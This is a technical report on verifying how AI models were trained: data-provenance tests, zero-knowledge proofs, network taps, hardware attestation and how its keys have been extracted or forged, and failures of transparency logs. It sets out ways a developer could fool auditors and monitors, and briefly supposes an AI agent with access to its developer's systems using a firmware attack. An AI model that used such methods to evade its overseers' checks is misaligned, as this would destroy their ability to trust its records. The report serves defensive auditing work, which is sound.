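The test was run on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on models with up to a billion. On average, memorisation of an example was highest in the first weights saved after the model had seen it, then faded. This pattern breaks if a forger invents intermediate weights or joins two unrelated training runs. The test also gave a warning when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the examples it claimed to have used. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

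Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the auditor can't test for examples she has never seen. Repeating the affected part of the training exposes them, and in the experiments it revealed an extra 5% of computer code in a segment of ordinary web text. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples during the run and nobody can hash them beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that Choi and colleagues tested their defences against single attacks but not combinations.

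The auditor may also want to confirm that the developer did not use a certain file, such as one that lists applicants' ages. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses random checks that are meant to show, with a formal guarantee, that training did not use given data. This evidence covers only the run that the auditor checks, so it can't rule out that the developer used the file in another run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

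The checks described so far require someone to see the data and weights or to trust a sealed cluster. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both by showing the auditor that a particular computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private inputs. It covers one execution, unlike the machine-checked proofs in earlier sections, which cover a program on every input. The developer could use one to prove that a training step on the file in entry 2 turned one logged set of weights into the next, without showing the auditor the applications or the model.

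These proofs take a lot of computing. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compiled the computing requirements of the systems zkPoT, DPproof, ZKAudit and Kaizen. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a figure for VeriLoRA, a fine-tuning system.

| System | Model | Number of weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour of preparation |
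| DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, for images | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, for images | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, a language model | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 steps for a model with 10 million weights would take 102 days. VeriLoRA handles a much larger model because it covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving 300 sampled steps would take about 21 hours, which is short enough to be practical for the hiring developer. However, VeriLoRA and similar systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed, and the result may not match the hash in entry 7.

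Liang and colleagues' own scheme avoids the training steps. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor picks test data, and the developer proves how large the model's error is on that data. They estimate that the proof would take 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added up benchmarks for separate operations to get these figures and did not time a complete proof. The auditor could use the scheme to compare the hiring model's errors for older and younger applicants, but not to check whether entry 2 is true.

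A developer who knows the test data in advance could fit the model to it, so it matters when the developer learns the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for certifying models. Most either did not specify this timing or assumed that the developer's model or training data was trustworthy.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a method for much larger models. The developer would prove that randomly chosen entries of each matrix calculation are correct, in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. For a model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that the method would slow training by 2–10%. A proof of one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so 300 of them would cost $4.2 million for a training run worth about $100 million. They expect a deployable prototype to take about three years. Nobody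 has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the weight-update calculation for a full language model in this arithmetic, and they say a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force a redesign.

They also point out that the developer produces all the hashes the auditor relies on, so it could invent a consistent set for "phantom computations", which its machines never performed as part of the real training. To prevent this, they want an independent device to record what the machines send one another.

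### Recording traffic outside the developer's software

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a detailed design around such devices. It is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The design is meant for a treaty between rival states, so it assumes that neither side trusts the other's chips. It works as follows:

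1. A network tap, a device attached to the cable, copies all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and hashes it. The tap has fixed circuits and does not interpret the contents.
2. Only the hashes leave the site. The operator and the inspector both store them and note when they arrived.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which states what each range of hashes contains.
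4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own site.
5. At least three groups of computers, trusted by the operator, the inspector and a third party respectively, check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

The main change for the auditor is that the tap captures data outside the developer's machines, whereas Atlas's client program runs on them and trusted execution environments would sit on them too. If the training program loads the unbalanced file over a tapped cable, the tap hashes that file regardless of what the script writes in entry 2. The developer then has to declare the file in its manifest, or mislabel it and hope the auditor never picks those hashes to check. Deleting the data does not help, because Cankaya counts missing data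 as a failed check.

Sampling works well at large scale. Cankaya considers 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 randomly chosen requests passed their checks, an inspector could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model with 13 billion weights, 100 GPUs could supply that many checks using existing zero-knowledge proofs.

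The design requires the tapped cable to be the only way for data to get in or out, so inspectors have to watch the building, the people who enter it and the cabling, and look for hidden signals sent by radio, sound or power line. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such signals below a few thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, the operator would need three and a half years to smuggle out a 14-gigabyte model, but could get a 20-megabyte file of job applications in within two days.

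A file could also be on the servers before anyone installs the tap. To address this, Cankaya suggests filling all the memory and disks with random data, then requiring the servers to return random pieces of it within a short time limit. A server that had kept the old file would lack room for some of the random data. Wiping the working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping the disks would take hours.

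Nobody has built the whole system. Training is also harder to monitor than answering requests, because the servers exchange far more data during training. The inspector needs either a perimeter around the entire training cluster or taps on its fastest internal links.

### Runs that nobody recorded

Consider again the developer who ran the fine-tuning three times and recorded only the third run. Every recorded step is true, so *f* = 0, and the auditor's chance of finding a false step is:

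1 − (1 − 0)<sup>*k*</sup> = 0

This holds for every *k*. Even if she repeated the entire third run, she would learn nothing about the other two. A tap helps because it lets her sample from all the traffic on the cable, including traffic from runs that the developer left out of its log. It doesn't help with machines that have no tap.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) borrows two terms from arms control for this distinction. Correctness means that known chips are doing what their owner declared. Completeness means that the inspectors know about every GPU that could train a model. An auditor of one company's records needs a similar kind of completeness, where the log covers every run on every machine. She can look for evidence of it in the company's chips, power use or network traffic.

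| What the auditor accounts for | What she compares | What she has to assume | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Total GPU-hours available and GPU-hours of verified work | She knows of every GPU, and each declared job took as much work as claimed | Runs on rented or undisclosed GPUs |
| Power | Electricity used and electricity that the declared work needs | The meters cover every supply, and she knows what each kind of work draws | Runs on off-grid power, or too small for the meters to distinguish |
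| Traffic | Everything that crossed the cables and the developer's manifest | No other connection exists, and the machines were empty at the start | Runs on data that arrived by another route |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes adding up all the declared and verified uses of chips and checking that too little capacity is left over for a forbidden run. A site with 1,000 GPUs has 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the auditor can verify 700,000 of them, hidden work took at most 20,000 GPU-hours. Inspectors could use manufacturers' sales records to find out how many GPUs exist, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests for a treaty.

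The declared work is difficult to measure too. An operator might report a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because programs often repeat calculations to save memory. If an auditor allows for this, a dishonest operator can claim repetitions that never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also notes that an operator might run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its physical signature the same, and use the time saved for something else.

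Power use is easier to observe from outside. One H100, a common AI chip, draws 700 watts. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city and is visible in satellite and heat images. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a national electricity grid's accounts and leaves off-grid power for later research.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that works at a much finer scale. The monitor is trained on the electric current GPUs draw during declared work, and it flags anything that looks different. Inspectors set the alarm threshold so that declared work rarely triggers it. In one test, the data used to set the threshold included a kind of declared work that the monitor had not been trained on. This pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.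 Nobody had cheated to raise the threshold, and inspectors would have had no sign of the failure because the monitor raised no alarms on declared work.

Network traffic can reveal undeclared training steps when a run spans several machines, because the machines have to exchange data at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would compare the number of exchanges with the number of steps in the record. But their taps do not capture traffic between the GPUs inside one machine, and a small fine-tuning run may need only one machine. Cankaya's taps might still record the dataset entering the machine and the weights leaving it.

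All these methods work better for large runs than for small ones. Suppose each of the two hidden fine-tuning runs used eight GPUs for five hours. Together they would have used about 56 kilowatt-hours and 80 GPU-hours, which is 0.011% of the month's GPU-hours at the site with 1,000 GPUs. The 20,000 GPU-hours that the auditor could not verify could include 250 such pairs.

She would do better to narrow the question before the work starts. The developer could agree to do all its fine-tuning of the hiring model on one rented machine that it uses for nothing else. The cloud provider's bill would then show whether that machine did more work than entry 6 reports. She would still have to trust the provider and assume that the developer did no fine-tuning on a machine or account she doesn't know about.

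## How hardware vouches for the software that ran, and how that has failed

Suppose the developer agrees to do all its fine-tuning on one rented machine. A small program there reads the dataset, hashes it for entry 2 and passes the same bytes to the training program. A theorem guarantees that the small program's binary does this, but it covers only that binary. The developer's administrators could instead run a different program that hashes the balanced dataset and passes on the unbalanced one, and the auditor could not tell from the log.

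Hardware attestation is meant to show which program a machine loaded. A chip in the machine signs a statement about the software, and an auditor compares it with the file named in the theorem. She needs the attestation to identify the file and the proof to know what that file does.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. In measured boot, each stage first hashes the next one and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security component that AICert relies on. The TPM keeps the result in a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only ask the TPM to apply this rule:

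new register = HASH(old register ‖ measurement)

The register holds zero when the machine powers up. Suppose three components start in turn, with measurements *f*, *k* and *p*:

| Step | Who measures what | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first boot code measures the firmware | *r*<sub>1</sub> = HASH(0 ‖ *f*) |
| 2 | The firmware measures the operating system | *r*<sub>2</sub> = HASH(*r*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *k*) |
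| 3 | The operating system measures the logging program | *r*<sub>3</sub> = HASH(*r*<sub>2</sub> ‖ *p*) |

The register works like a hash chain of log entries, and an auditor who has the three files can compute *r*<sub>3</sub> herself. If an administrator starts a different program, its measurement *p*′ leads to a different final value. That program can send the TPM more measurements, but it can't feasibly find one that brings the register back to *r*<sub>3</sub>. An altered operating system could report *p* while it starts something else, but the firmware would already have measured that operating system, so *r*<sub>2</sub> would be wrong.

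Nothing measures the first boot code. If the developer can replace it, the replacement can send *f*, *k* and *p* to the TPM and then run anything. Manufacturers therefore try to put this code where the machine's owner can't change it.

AICert uses this mechanism, but *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) said that no third party had audited AICert yet and that its robustness was untested.

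### The signed report

The auditor also needs evidence that the value came from a real chip. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's server processors provide it. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, the family key signs a key for each individual chip, and the chip's key signs the report. The auditor then makes six checks:

1. The report contains a fresh random number, so it is not an old report.
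2. The certificates lead back to AMD's root key, of which she already holds a copy.
3. AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
4. The signature on the report is valid.
5. The measurement equals the value she computed from the software.
6. The settings are acceptable. For example, debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough.

The first four checks establish only that a genuine AMD chip recently produced the report. The fifth links the report to the theorem, but it works only if every component has a reproducible build.

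The report also has 64 bytes that the software on the machine can fill with any data. The logging program can create a signing key when it starts and put the hash of the public key there. If the private key never leaves the program, a valid signature on entry 2 shows that the measured program wrote the entry. Without this hash in the report, the developer could show the auditor a genuine report about one program and entries written by another.

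An auditor who arrives a year later can't supply a random number for a report made during training. The logging program can instead use the hash of the log's latest witnessed checkpoint, and then log the report. This shows that the report was made after the checkpoint whose hash it contains and before the first checkpoint that covers it. Someone who steals the chip's key in 2027 still can't insert a forged report into the witnessed log for 2026.

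### Confidential virtual machines

Measured boot doesn't stop an administrator from changing the program's memory after it starts. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. On current servers it usually protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor controls the virtual machines that share a server. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. SEV-SNP also detects when the hypervisor swaps, replays or moves the virtual machine's memory pages.

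As Asad and colleagues explain, AMD's chip measures the virtual machine one page at a time:

new digest = HASH(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

The final digest changes if anyone alters a byte, loads a page at another address or loads the pages in a different order. It usually covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, the first files the kernel needs, the start-up options and the processor's starting state. It does not cover programs the machine loads from disk afterwards. If the logging program is on the disk, the measured part must contain a hash of the disk and check the disk against it. Otherwise the developer can replace the logging program and still get a report with the correct digest.

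Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. The chip will accurately report a program's digest even if the program has a backdoor. It also can't detect whether an attacker took over the operating system an hour after launch by sending it malformed input.

According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the chip, signs reports with a key unique to the device. Intel's reports instead depend on Intel software that runs in a protected environment and holds the key that certifies them.

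### Graphics processors

A report about the main processor does not cover the GPUs that do the training. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs in the H100 generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing, and the GPU signs reports with a key derived from a hierarchy of such identities. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the data they exchange.

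Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their server did not support multi-GPU mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer arrangement that also encrypts the links between GPUs.

The auditor now has two reports and needs to know that they concern the same computer. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one solution, in which the software puts the GPU's report into the free field of the Intel report, so that one Intel signature covers both. However, someone who can forge that signature can attach a genuine report from a GPU in another building.

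The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration but not which dataset the GPU processed. The auditor depends on the software in the virtual machine that sends the GPU its work to identify the dataset.

### The trusted computing base of one training job

Take a fine-tuning run on an AMD server with an H100, the combination that Gu and colleagues tested. The auditor's confidence in entry 2 would depend on these parts:

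| Part | What its failure could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Expose or change protected memory | Closed |
| Microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor | The same | Closed |
| Security processor's firmware | Produce a false measurement or report | Partly open since 2023, but the first boot code is closed |
| TPM, if the job uses one | Misstate what the machine loaded | Public specification, mostly closed products |
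| Virtual machine's firmware and operating system | Let an attacker alter the logging program | Open, not proved as a whole |
| Logging program | Write a false entry | Small enough to prove |
| Training program and its libraries | Load a second dataset | Open in part, not proved |
| GPU and its firmware | Compute something else, or issue a false report | Closed |
| GPU driver | Send the GPU different data | Kernel part open, the rest closed |
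| AMD's and NVIDIA's root keys | Certify fake chips | Closed |
| People with physical access | Tamper with the hardware | Open to inspection |

The table omits the hypervisor and the server's own boot firmware because SEV-SNP is designed to work even if an attacker controls both. A table for an ordinary TPM without a confidential virtual machine would have to include them.

Closed components are hard even for specialists to assess. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk attributed the GPU's attestation to one internal processor, while NVIDIA's patents attributed it to another. They could not determine which was correct because the firmware is secret, although both processors belong to the trusted part. Openness helps, but it does not by itself guarantee security. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recount that after AMD published part of its security firmware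 in 2023, a researcher found typing errors and missing input checks in it.

### Proofs about firmware and monitors

Some of these layers are small enough to verify formally. The most advanced results concern Arm processors, where a small program called a monitor separates protected virtual machines from everything else. *Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software* (Yang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of four existing programs without changing their code.

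Their main property, noninterference, concerns two copies of the system that are identical except for the secrets inside a protected virtual machine. If the untrusted software sees the same thing in both copies after every operation, it can't learn the secrets. If the monitor takes back a page of memory and gives it to the untrusted software without erasing it first, that software can see a difference between the copies, and the proof fails. The researchers' tool, Spoq2, breaks each operation into its possible paths, discards those that secrets can't affect and passes the rest to an automated solver.

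| Program | Lines of code | What the proof covers | Time to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-RMM, Arm's monitor for protected virtual machines | 5,500 | Others can't read or change a machine's memory and processor state | 255 minutes |
| TF-A, Arm's most privileged firmware | 10,000 | Its services don't leak a machine's processor state | 84 minutes |
| SeKVM, the core of a Linux hypervisor | 4,000 | Others can't read or change a machine's memory and processor state | 48 minutes |
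| Komodo, a monitor for protected programs | 1,500 | The operating system can't influence or observe a protected program | 40 seconds |

The proofs allow deliberate exceptions, such as passing values between the two sides in registers. The work also uncovered two bugs in SeKVM, including a missing lock on a table that controls memory access.

The researchers wrote about 2,000 lines of definitions for TF-RMM, while an earlier project needed 10,300 lines for a prototype half its size. In exchange, readers have to trust more tools. Besides the security properties and the proof checker, they must trust a description of the machine, a translator, the automated solver and about 9,000 lines of checking code in Spoq2.

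The TF-A proof does not cover the boot stages, which finish before the services start. This matters to the auditor because measured boot depends on boot code like this. The proof's machine model also has limits. It consists of registers and memory, so it leaves out timing leaks, and it assumes that memory returns what the processor stored there. A complete proof of the monitor would therefore not protect against an attacker who tampers with the memory hardware.

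The Arm results also don't apply to the AMD and Intel servers that usually host NVIDIA's GPUs. Shen and Qin cite one related result for AMD, a verified security module called VeriSMo that runs inside a confidential virtual machine. It would protect the virtual machine's software from some attacks, but it still depends on AMD's chip and firmware.

### Attacks on the memory hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat its hardware protections with cheap equipment. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the equipment cost for these two attacks between $50 and $1,000, and KU Leuven put Battering RAM's below 50 euros.

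*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the problem to DDR5, the current generation of memory. The attack used less than $1,000 of equipment, which hobbyists can buy second-hand; an earlier estimate for such a set-up was about $170,000. A newer attack, DDRop, needs equipment worth less than $200 and only brief access to the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

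| Result | Assumption that fell | Affected protection | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Someone who observes encrypted memory can't learn the attestation key | Intel SGX, which protects single programs | Physical |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Nobody outside the processor can read or change protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | An up-to-date server keeps its attestation key secret | Intel SGX and TDX, with effects on AMD and NVIDIA | Physical, with control of the server's software |
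| DDRop, September 2026 | The processor always reads the latest data from memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access, with control of the server's software |

TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, did the most damage to attestation. They took a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date and extracted the key that certifies Intel's attestation reports. They could then sign reports about software that had no protection. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

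Because they could forge the Intel report, they could pass NVIDIA's attestation without breaking its chip. They could attach a GPU report from a different computer and run the work without protection. A developer could use such a forgery to defeat the auditor's fifth check, by writing the expected measurement into the report and running any program it liked.

The vendors mostly answered that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It also said that an integrity mode on some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel repeated its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the attack of that name reached the newer processors. Chuang and colleagues report Intel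 as saying that no microcode update can repair the memory encryption in existing chips.

AMD declined to provide fixes in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It also declined in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a report from researchers who included members of the Battering RAM team. But when AMD described another physical attack as outside its threat model in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026), it had already released firmware updates against that attack. An auditor can check a bit in the attestation report to see whether a server has the update.

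### Attacks through software alone

Physical attacks might matter less if the auditor could lock the server room, but several results from 2026 need no physical access. One defeated AMD's protection against old firmware. AMD gives each chip a root secret and derives a chain of values from it, which in simplified form is:

*s*<sub>255</sub> = root secret

*s*<sub>i−1</sub> = HASH(*s*<sub>i</sub>)

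Firmware with security version *i* receives *s*<sub>i</sub> and derives its signing key from it. The firmware can compute the values for older versions but not newer ones. An attacker who breaks into version 3 therefore can't sign a report as version 4, and the auditor can require version 4.

This protection fails if someone obtains the root secret, because every other value is derived from it. Shen and Qin obtained it on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan. They needed full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its stored firmware, both of which an owner has. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on an earlier one, which exploited a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021. An auditor judging a report from a Milan chip still faces the risk that it was forged, even if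 it names the newest firmware.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another software attack that forges AMD's reports. It disproved the assumption that hostile boot firmware can't mislead the security processor while the machine starts. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted in its own threat model (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*), so the promised protection should have covered this attack.

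The Hacker News reported three more attacks on AMD's protection in 2026:

- **StackWarp** (January) lets someone who controls the host run code inside a confidential virtual machine. Shen and Qin write that AMD answered it with updates.
- **Skyfall** (November) lets the host read data inside the virtual machine.
- **Mior** (November) lets a host that also controls the boot firmware read and change the machine's memory and fake its attestation report.

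AMD listed firmware and microcode fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to get it from their server maker, so an auditor can't assume in early December 2026 that a server is fully fixed.

Vendors expect auditors to keep up with such repairs. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* tells those who rely on attestation to compare a machine's report with signed reference values after an update. This check detects servers with old firmware, but it would not have revealed that Chuang and colleagues had taken the key from an up-to-date server.

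Side channels leak secrets through effects such as timing or the use of shared caches. In April 2026, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to a study that claimed a malicious host could infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines through side channels. Intel said the software inside the machine can prevent such leaks by following Intel's guidelines. AMD's *TDXRay* called the techniques known and out of scope, and recommended programs whose running time does not depend on secrets.

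The auditor needs the hardware to hide the logging program's signing key from the developer, but not the job applications, which the developer already has. If the developer learns the key through a side channel, it can sign a false entry 2 outside the protected machine. The proof about the logging program should therefore cover its signing code's timing as well as its output. Even this would not be enough against physical attackers, since TEE.fail extracted the AMD keys from code designed to run in constant time.

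### When the suspect owns the machine

Cloud customers can often accept the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. Asad and colleagues explain that under SEV-SNP, customers don't have to trust the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor, but they do have to trust it not to attack the hardware. This makes sense for a customer who mainly fears a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator. A cloud provider also risks losing many customers if it tampers with their servers.

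A developer under audit may own the server, so it can work on the hardware for months without having to break in. If it wants a false entry 2 to pass, $1,000 for equipment is a small expense.

A developer with the attestation key from one genuine Intel server can forge reports about programs on any other computer, without touching the server that the auditor is watching. It could buy a spare server, extract the key in a private laboratory and use it for years, unless Intel revokes the certificate. Seals on the training machines would not reveal the extraction, because it happens on a different machine.

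Designs for attesting AI models often inherit the vendors' assumptions. *PAL\*M* (2026), which covers large generative models, assumes an adversary who controls the hypervisor, but it trusts Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100 and excludes physical attacks. The design can still be useful when an independent company runs the data centre. But if the developer runs its own data centre, physical attacks are among the first that an auditor should consider.

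Attestation protects much better against the other suspects. Neither an outside intruder working over the internet nor an AI agent with access to its developer's systems can normally reach the memory hardware. However, an agent that gained control of the host's boot firmware could use a software attack such as Mior.

### What the auditor can demand

The auditor can start with a list of the chips that are allowed to sign reports. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors known to be in secure places, so that a key from any other server is useless. On AMD's servers, the report normally identifies the individual chip. Some cloud providers use a different kind of signing key that hides the chip's identity, so the auditor would have to insist on the kind that identifies the chip. Intel says owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

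She also needs to know where those chips are, which an attestation report does not include. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes comparing the virtual machine's report with a TPM statement signed by the cloud provider, which would show that the machine runs on that provider's hardware. This suits the hiring developer, who rents one machine from an independent company, but it offers little when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as when Google trains a model in its own data centres.

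**Tamper-evident enclosures** would help when a developer could extract a key from the server. Payment terminals already have sensors that erase the terminal's keys when someone opens the case, and inspectors in other fields use numbered seals that break when removed. A server is harder to enclose because it needs airflow for cooling and technicians have to replace failed parts. Each repair would need a witness or a new seal. Someone must also seal the server before the developer is ever alone with it, because a key extracted before then would still work afterwards.

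**Inspections** can find equipment that is still in place. But if the developer has altered one of 1,000 servers, an inspector who opens 300 at random has only a 30% chance of choosing it. DDRop needs only brief access, so an attacker might remove the equipment before the inspector arrives. Inspections are therefore more useful for checking seals and the list of chips than as a standalone search. Cameras that the auditor controls could cover the time between visits.

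**Using chips from several vendors** makes some forgeries harder. Suppose an Intel server and an AMD server each run the verified logging program on the same data, and the auditor accepts entry 2 only if both sign the same hash. Mior, FABRICKED and the attack on Milan's root secret affect only AMD, so they would no longer be enough to forge the entry. The benefit is much smaller against physical attacks, because TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both vendors. As with proof checkers, using two systems helps only to the extent that they fail independently.

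Finding a second vendor for the GPU is harder, because different GPUs round numbers differently. The auditor can instead repeat a sample of the training steps on hardware that the developer never controlled, which doesn't depend on the developer's attestation keys. She would then need attestation mainly for facts she can't recompute, such as whether the logging program was running when the training began.

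## How working logs have failed, and what redundancy repairs

An attestation report from the training run helps the auditor only if the log that holds it still exists a year later and still matches its checkpoints. The best evidence on how often logs meet both conditions comes from Certificate Transparency, the longest-running large system of such logs, whose operators explain log failures on a public mailing list.

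In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He attributes one to an intruder and none to an operator trying to hide a certificate. The two largest groups, with six failures each, came from logs that accepted entries faster than they could add them to the tree and logs that kept entries in an unsuitable database.

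### One wrong bit

On 30 June 2021, the monitor Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. The root it had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries differed from the root in DigiCert's checkpoint for that size. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes tracing the fault to entry 65,562,066. He computed the entry's correct leaf hash, flipped its bits one at a time, and found one of the altered hashes in the tree. His message to the mailing list gives both hashes. The first byte of the hash should have been 183 but was 182, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

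In the eight-entry log, the same accident would turn B, the leaf hash of entry 2, into a slightly different value B′. The log would compute AB from A and B′, carry the error up to the root and sign a checkpoint. After that, the operator has no good option:

1. **Change entry 2 to fit B′.** The operator would have to find an input with a given hash, which is infeasible.
2. **Change B′ back to B.** This changes AB, ABCD and the root. The operator has already signed a different root for the same size, so a second signature would look exactly like a split view. Honest witnesses would also refuse the corrected tree.
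3. **Leave B′ in place.** Entry 2 can then never pass an inclusion check, and nobody who downloads the entries can reproduce the root.

Before signing, the operator could have recomputed the hash in an instant.

The damage is also hard to detect from outside. The other seven entries still pass their inclusion checks, because their proofs contain B′ or a node above it. A witness would still countersign later checkpoints, since it never reads the entries. Only someone who obtains entry 2 and hashes it would notice the damage.

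DigiCert stopped adding entries to Yeti2022, and Chrome retired the log in July 2021. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, returned entries that did not match its checkpoints, but its operator could repair it by returning the correct entries.

In May 2023, a bit flipped at an earlier stage in another DigiCert log, Nessie2024. According to Chrome (2023), the error changed the public key inside an entry, so the entry no longer matched the copy of the certificate stored with it. Ayer reported the mismatch. Correcting the entry would have changed a root that DigiCert had already signed, so Chrome retired this log as well.

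In *Handing random bitflips*, a discussion about Sigstore's log, Rekor, haydentherapper distinguishes errors that occur after an entry is hashed from those that occur before. If a stored entry changes after hashing, the operator can edit it back to match the tree. If it changes before hashing, the entry is probably unusable, and Rekor's operators would open a new log. For a provenance record, an error before hashing could be worse than a broken log. A flipped bit in the fingerprint in entry 2 would make it refer to a dataset that doesn't exist, and the entry would still pass every check on the tree. If the developer had signed the record before the bit flipped, the signature would no longer match.

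### Processors that miscalculate

Besides cosmic rays, manufacturing defects can cause such errors. Some processors leave the factory with defects that occasionally produce a wrong result with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google, Meta and Alibaba have published rates for their own machines. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's, and Meta (2025) gives a figure for its devices. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba.

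| Company | Chips that silently corrupt data, per million |
|---|---|
| Google | About 1,000 (between 318 and 1,857 on eleven platforms) |
| Meta | About 1,000 |
| Alibaba | 361 |

Meta estimates that radiation, an older problem, causes bit flips at a rate of about one fault per million devices. A defective chip makes errors repeatedly. In tests by Mitra and colleagues, the median defective processor gave a wrong output about once every 51 days of checking.

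Much of a log's computation is hashing, which a defective processor can get wrong. Wang and colleagues describe one processor whose checksum instruction sometimes gave wrong results, a fault that took weeks to diagnose, and another whose faulty hashing damaged a program's index. They found 90% of their defective processors before putting them into service. But at Google, a few days of testing before use caught only 12% of the defective machines on one platform, so a developer can't rely on testing new servers to find the defective ones.

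These errors are routine in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions in 54 days of training that Meta attributed to silent corruption, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. A log needs far fewer chips. At Google's rate of defective processors, a developer with three single-processor log servers has about a 0.3% chance that at least one is defective.

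The remedy takes so little computation that it is worth using anyway. A second machine can recompute the new hashes from the entries before the first machine signs the checkpoint. For a service that logs a billion 1,000-byte records a day, the second machine would have to hash about 12 megabytes a second, which an ordinary processor can easily do.

### A key that an intruder could have taken

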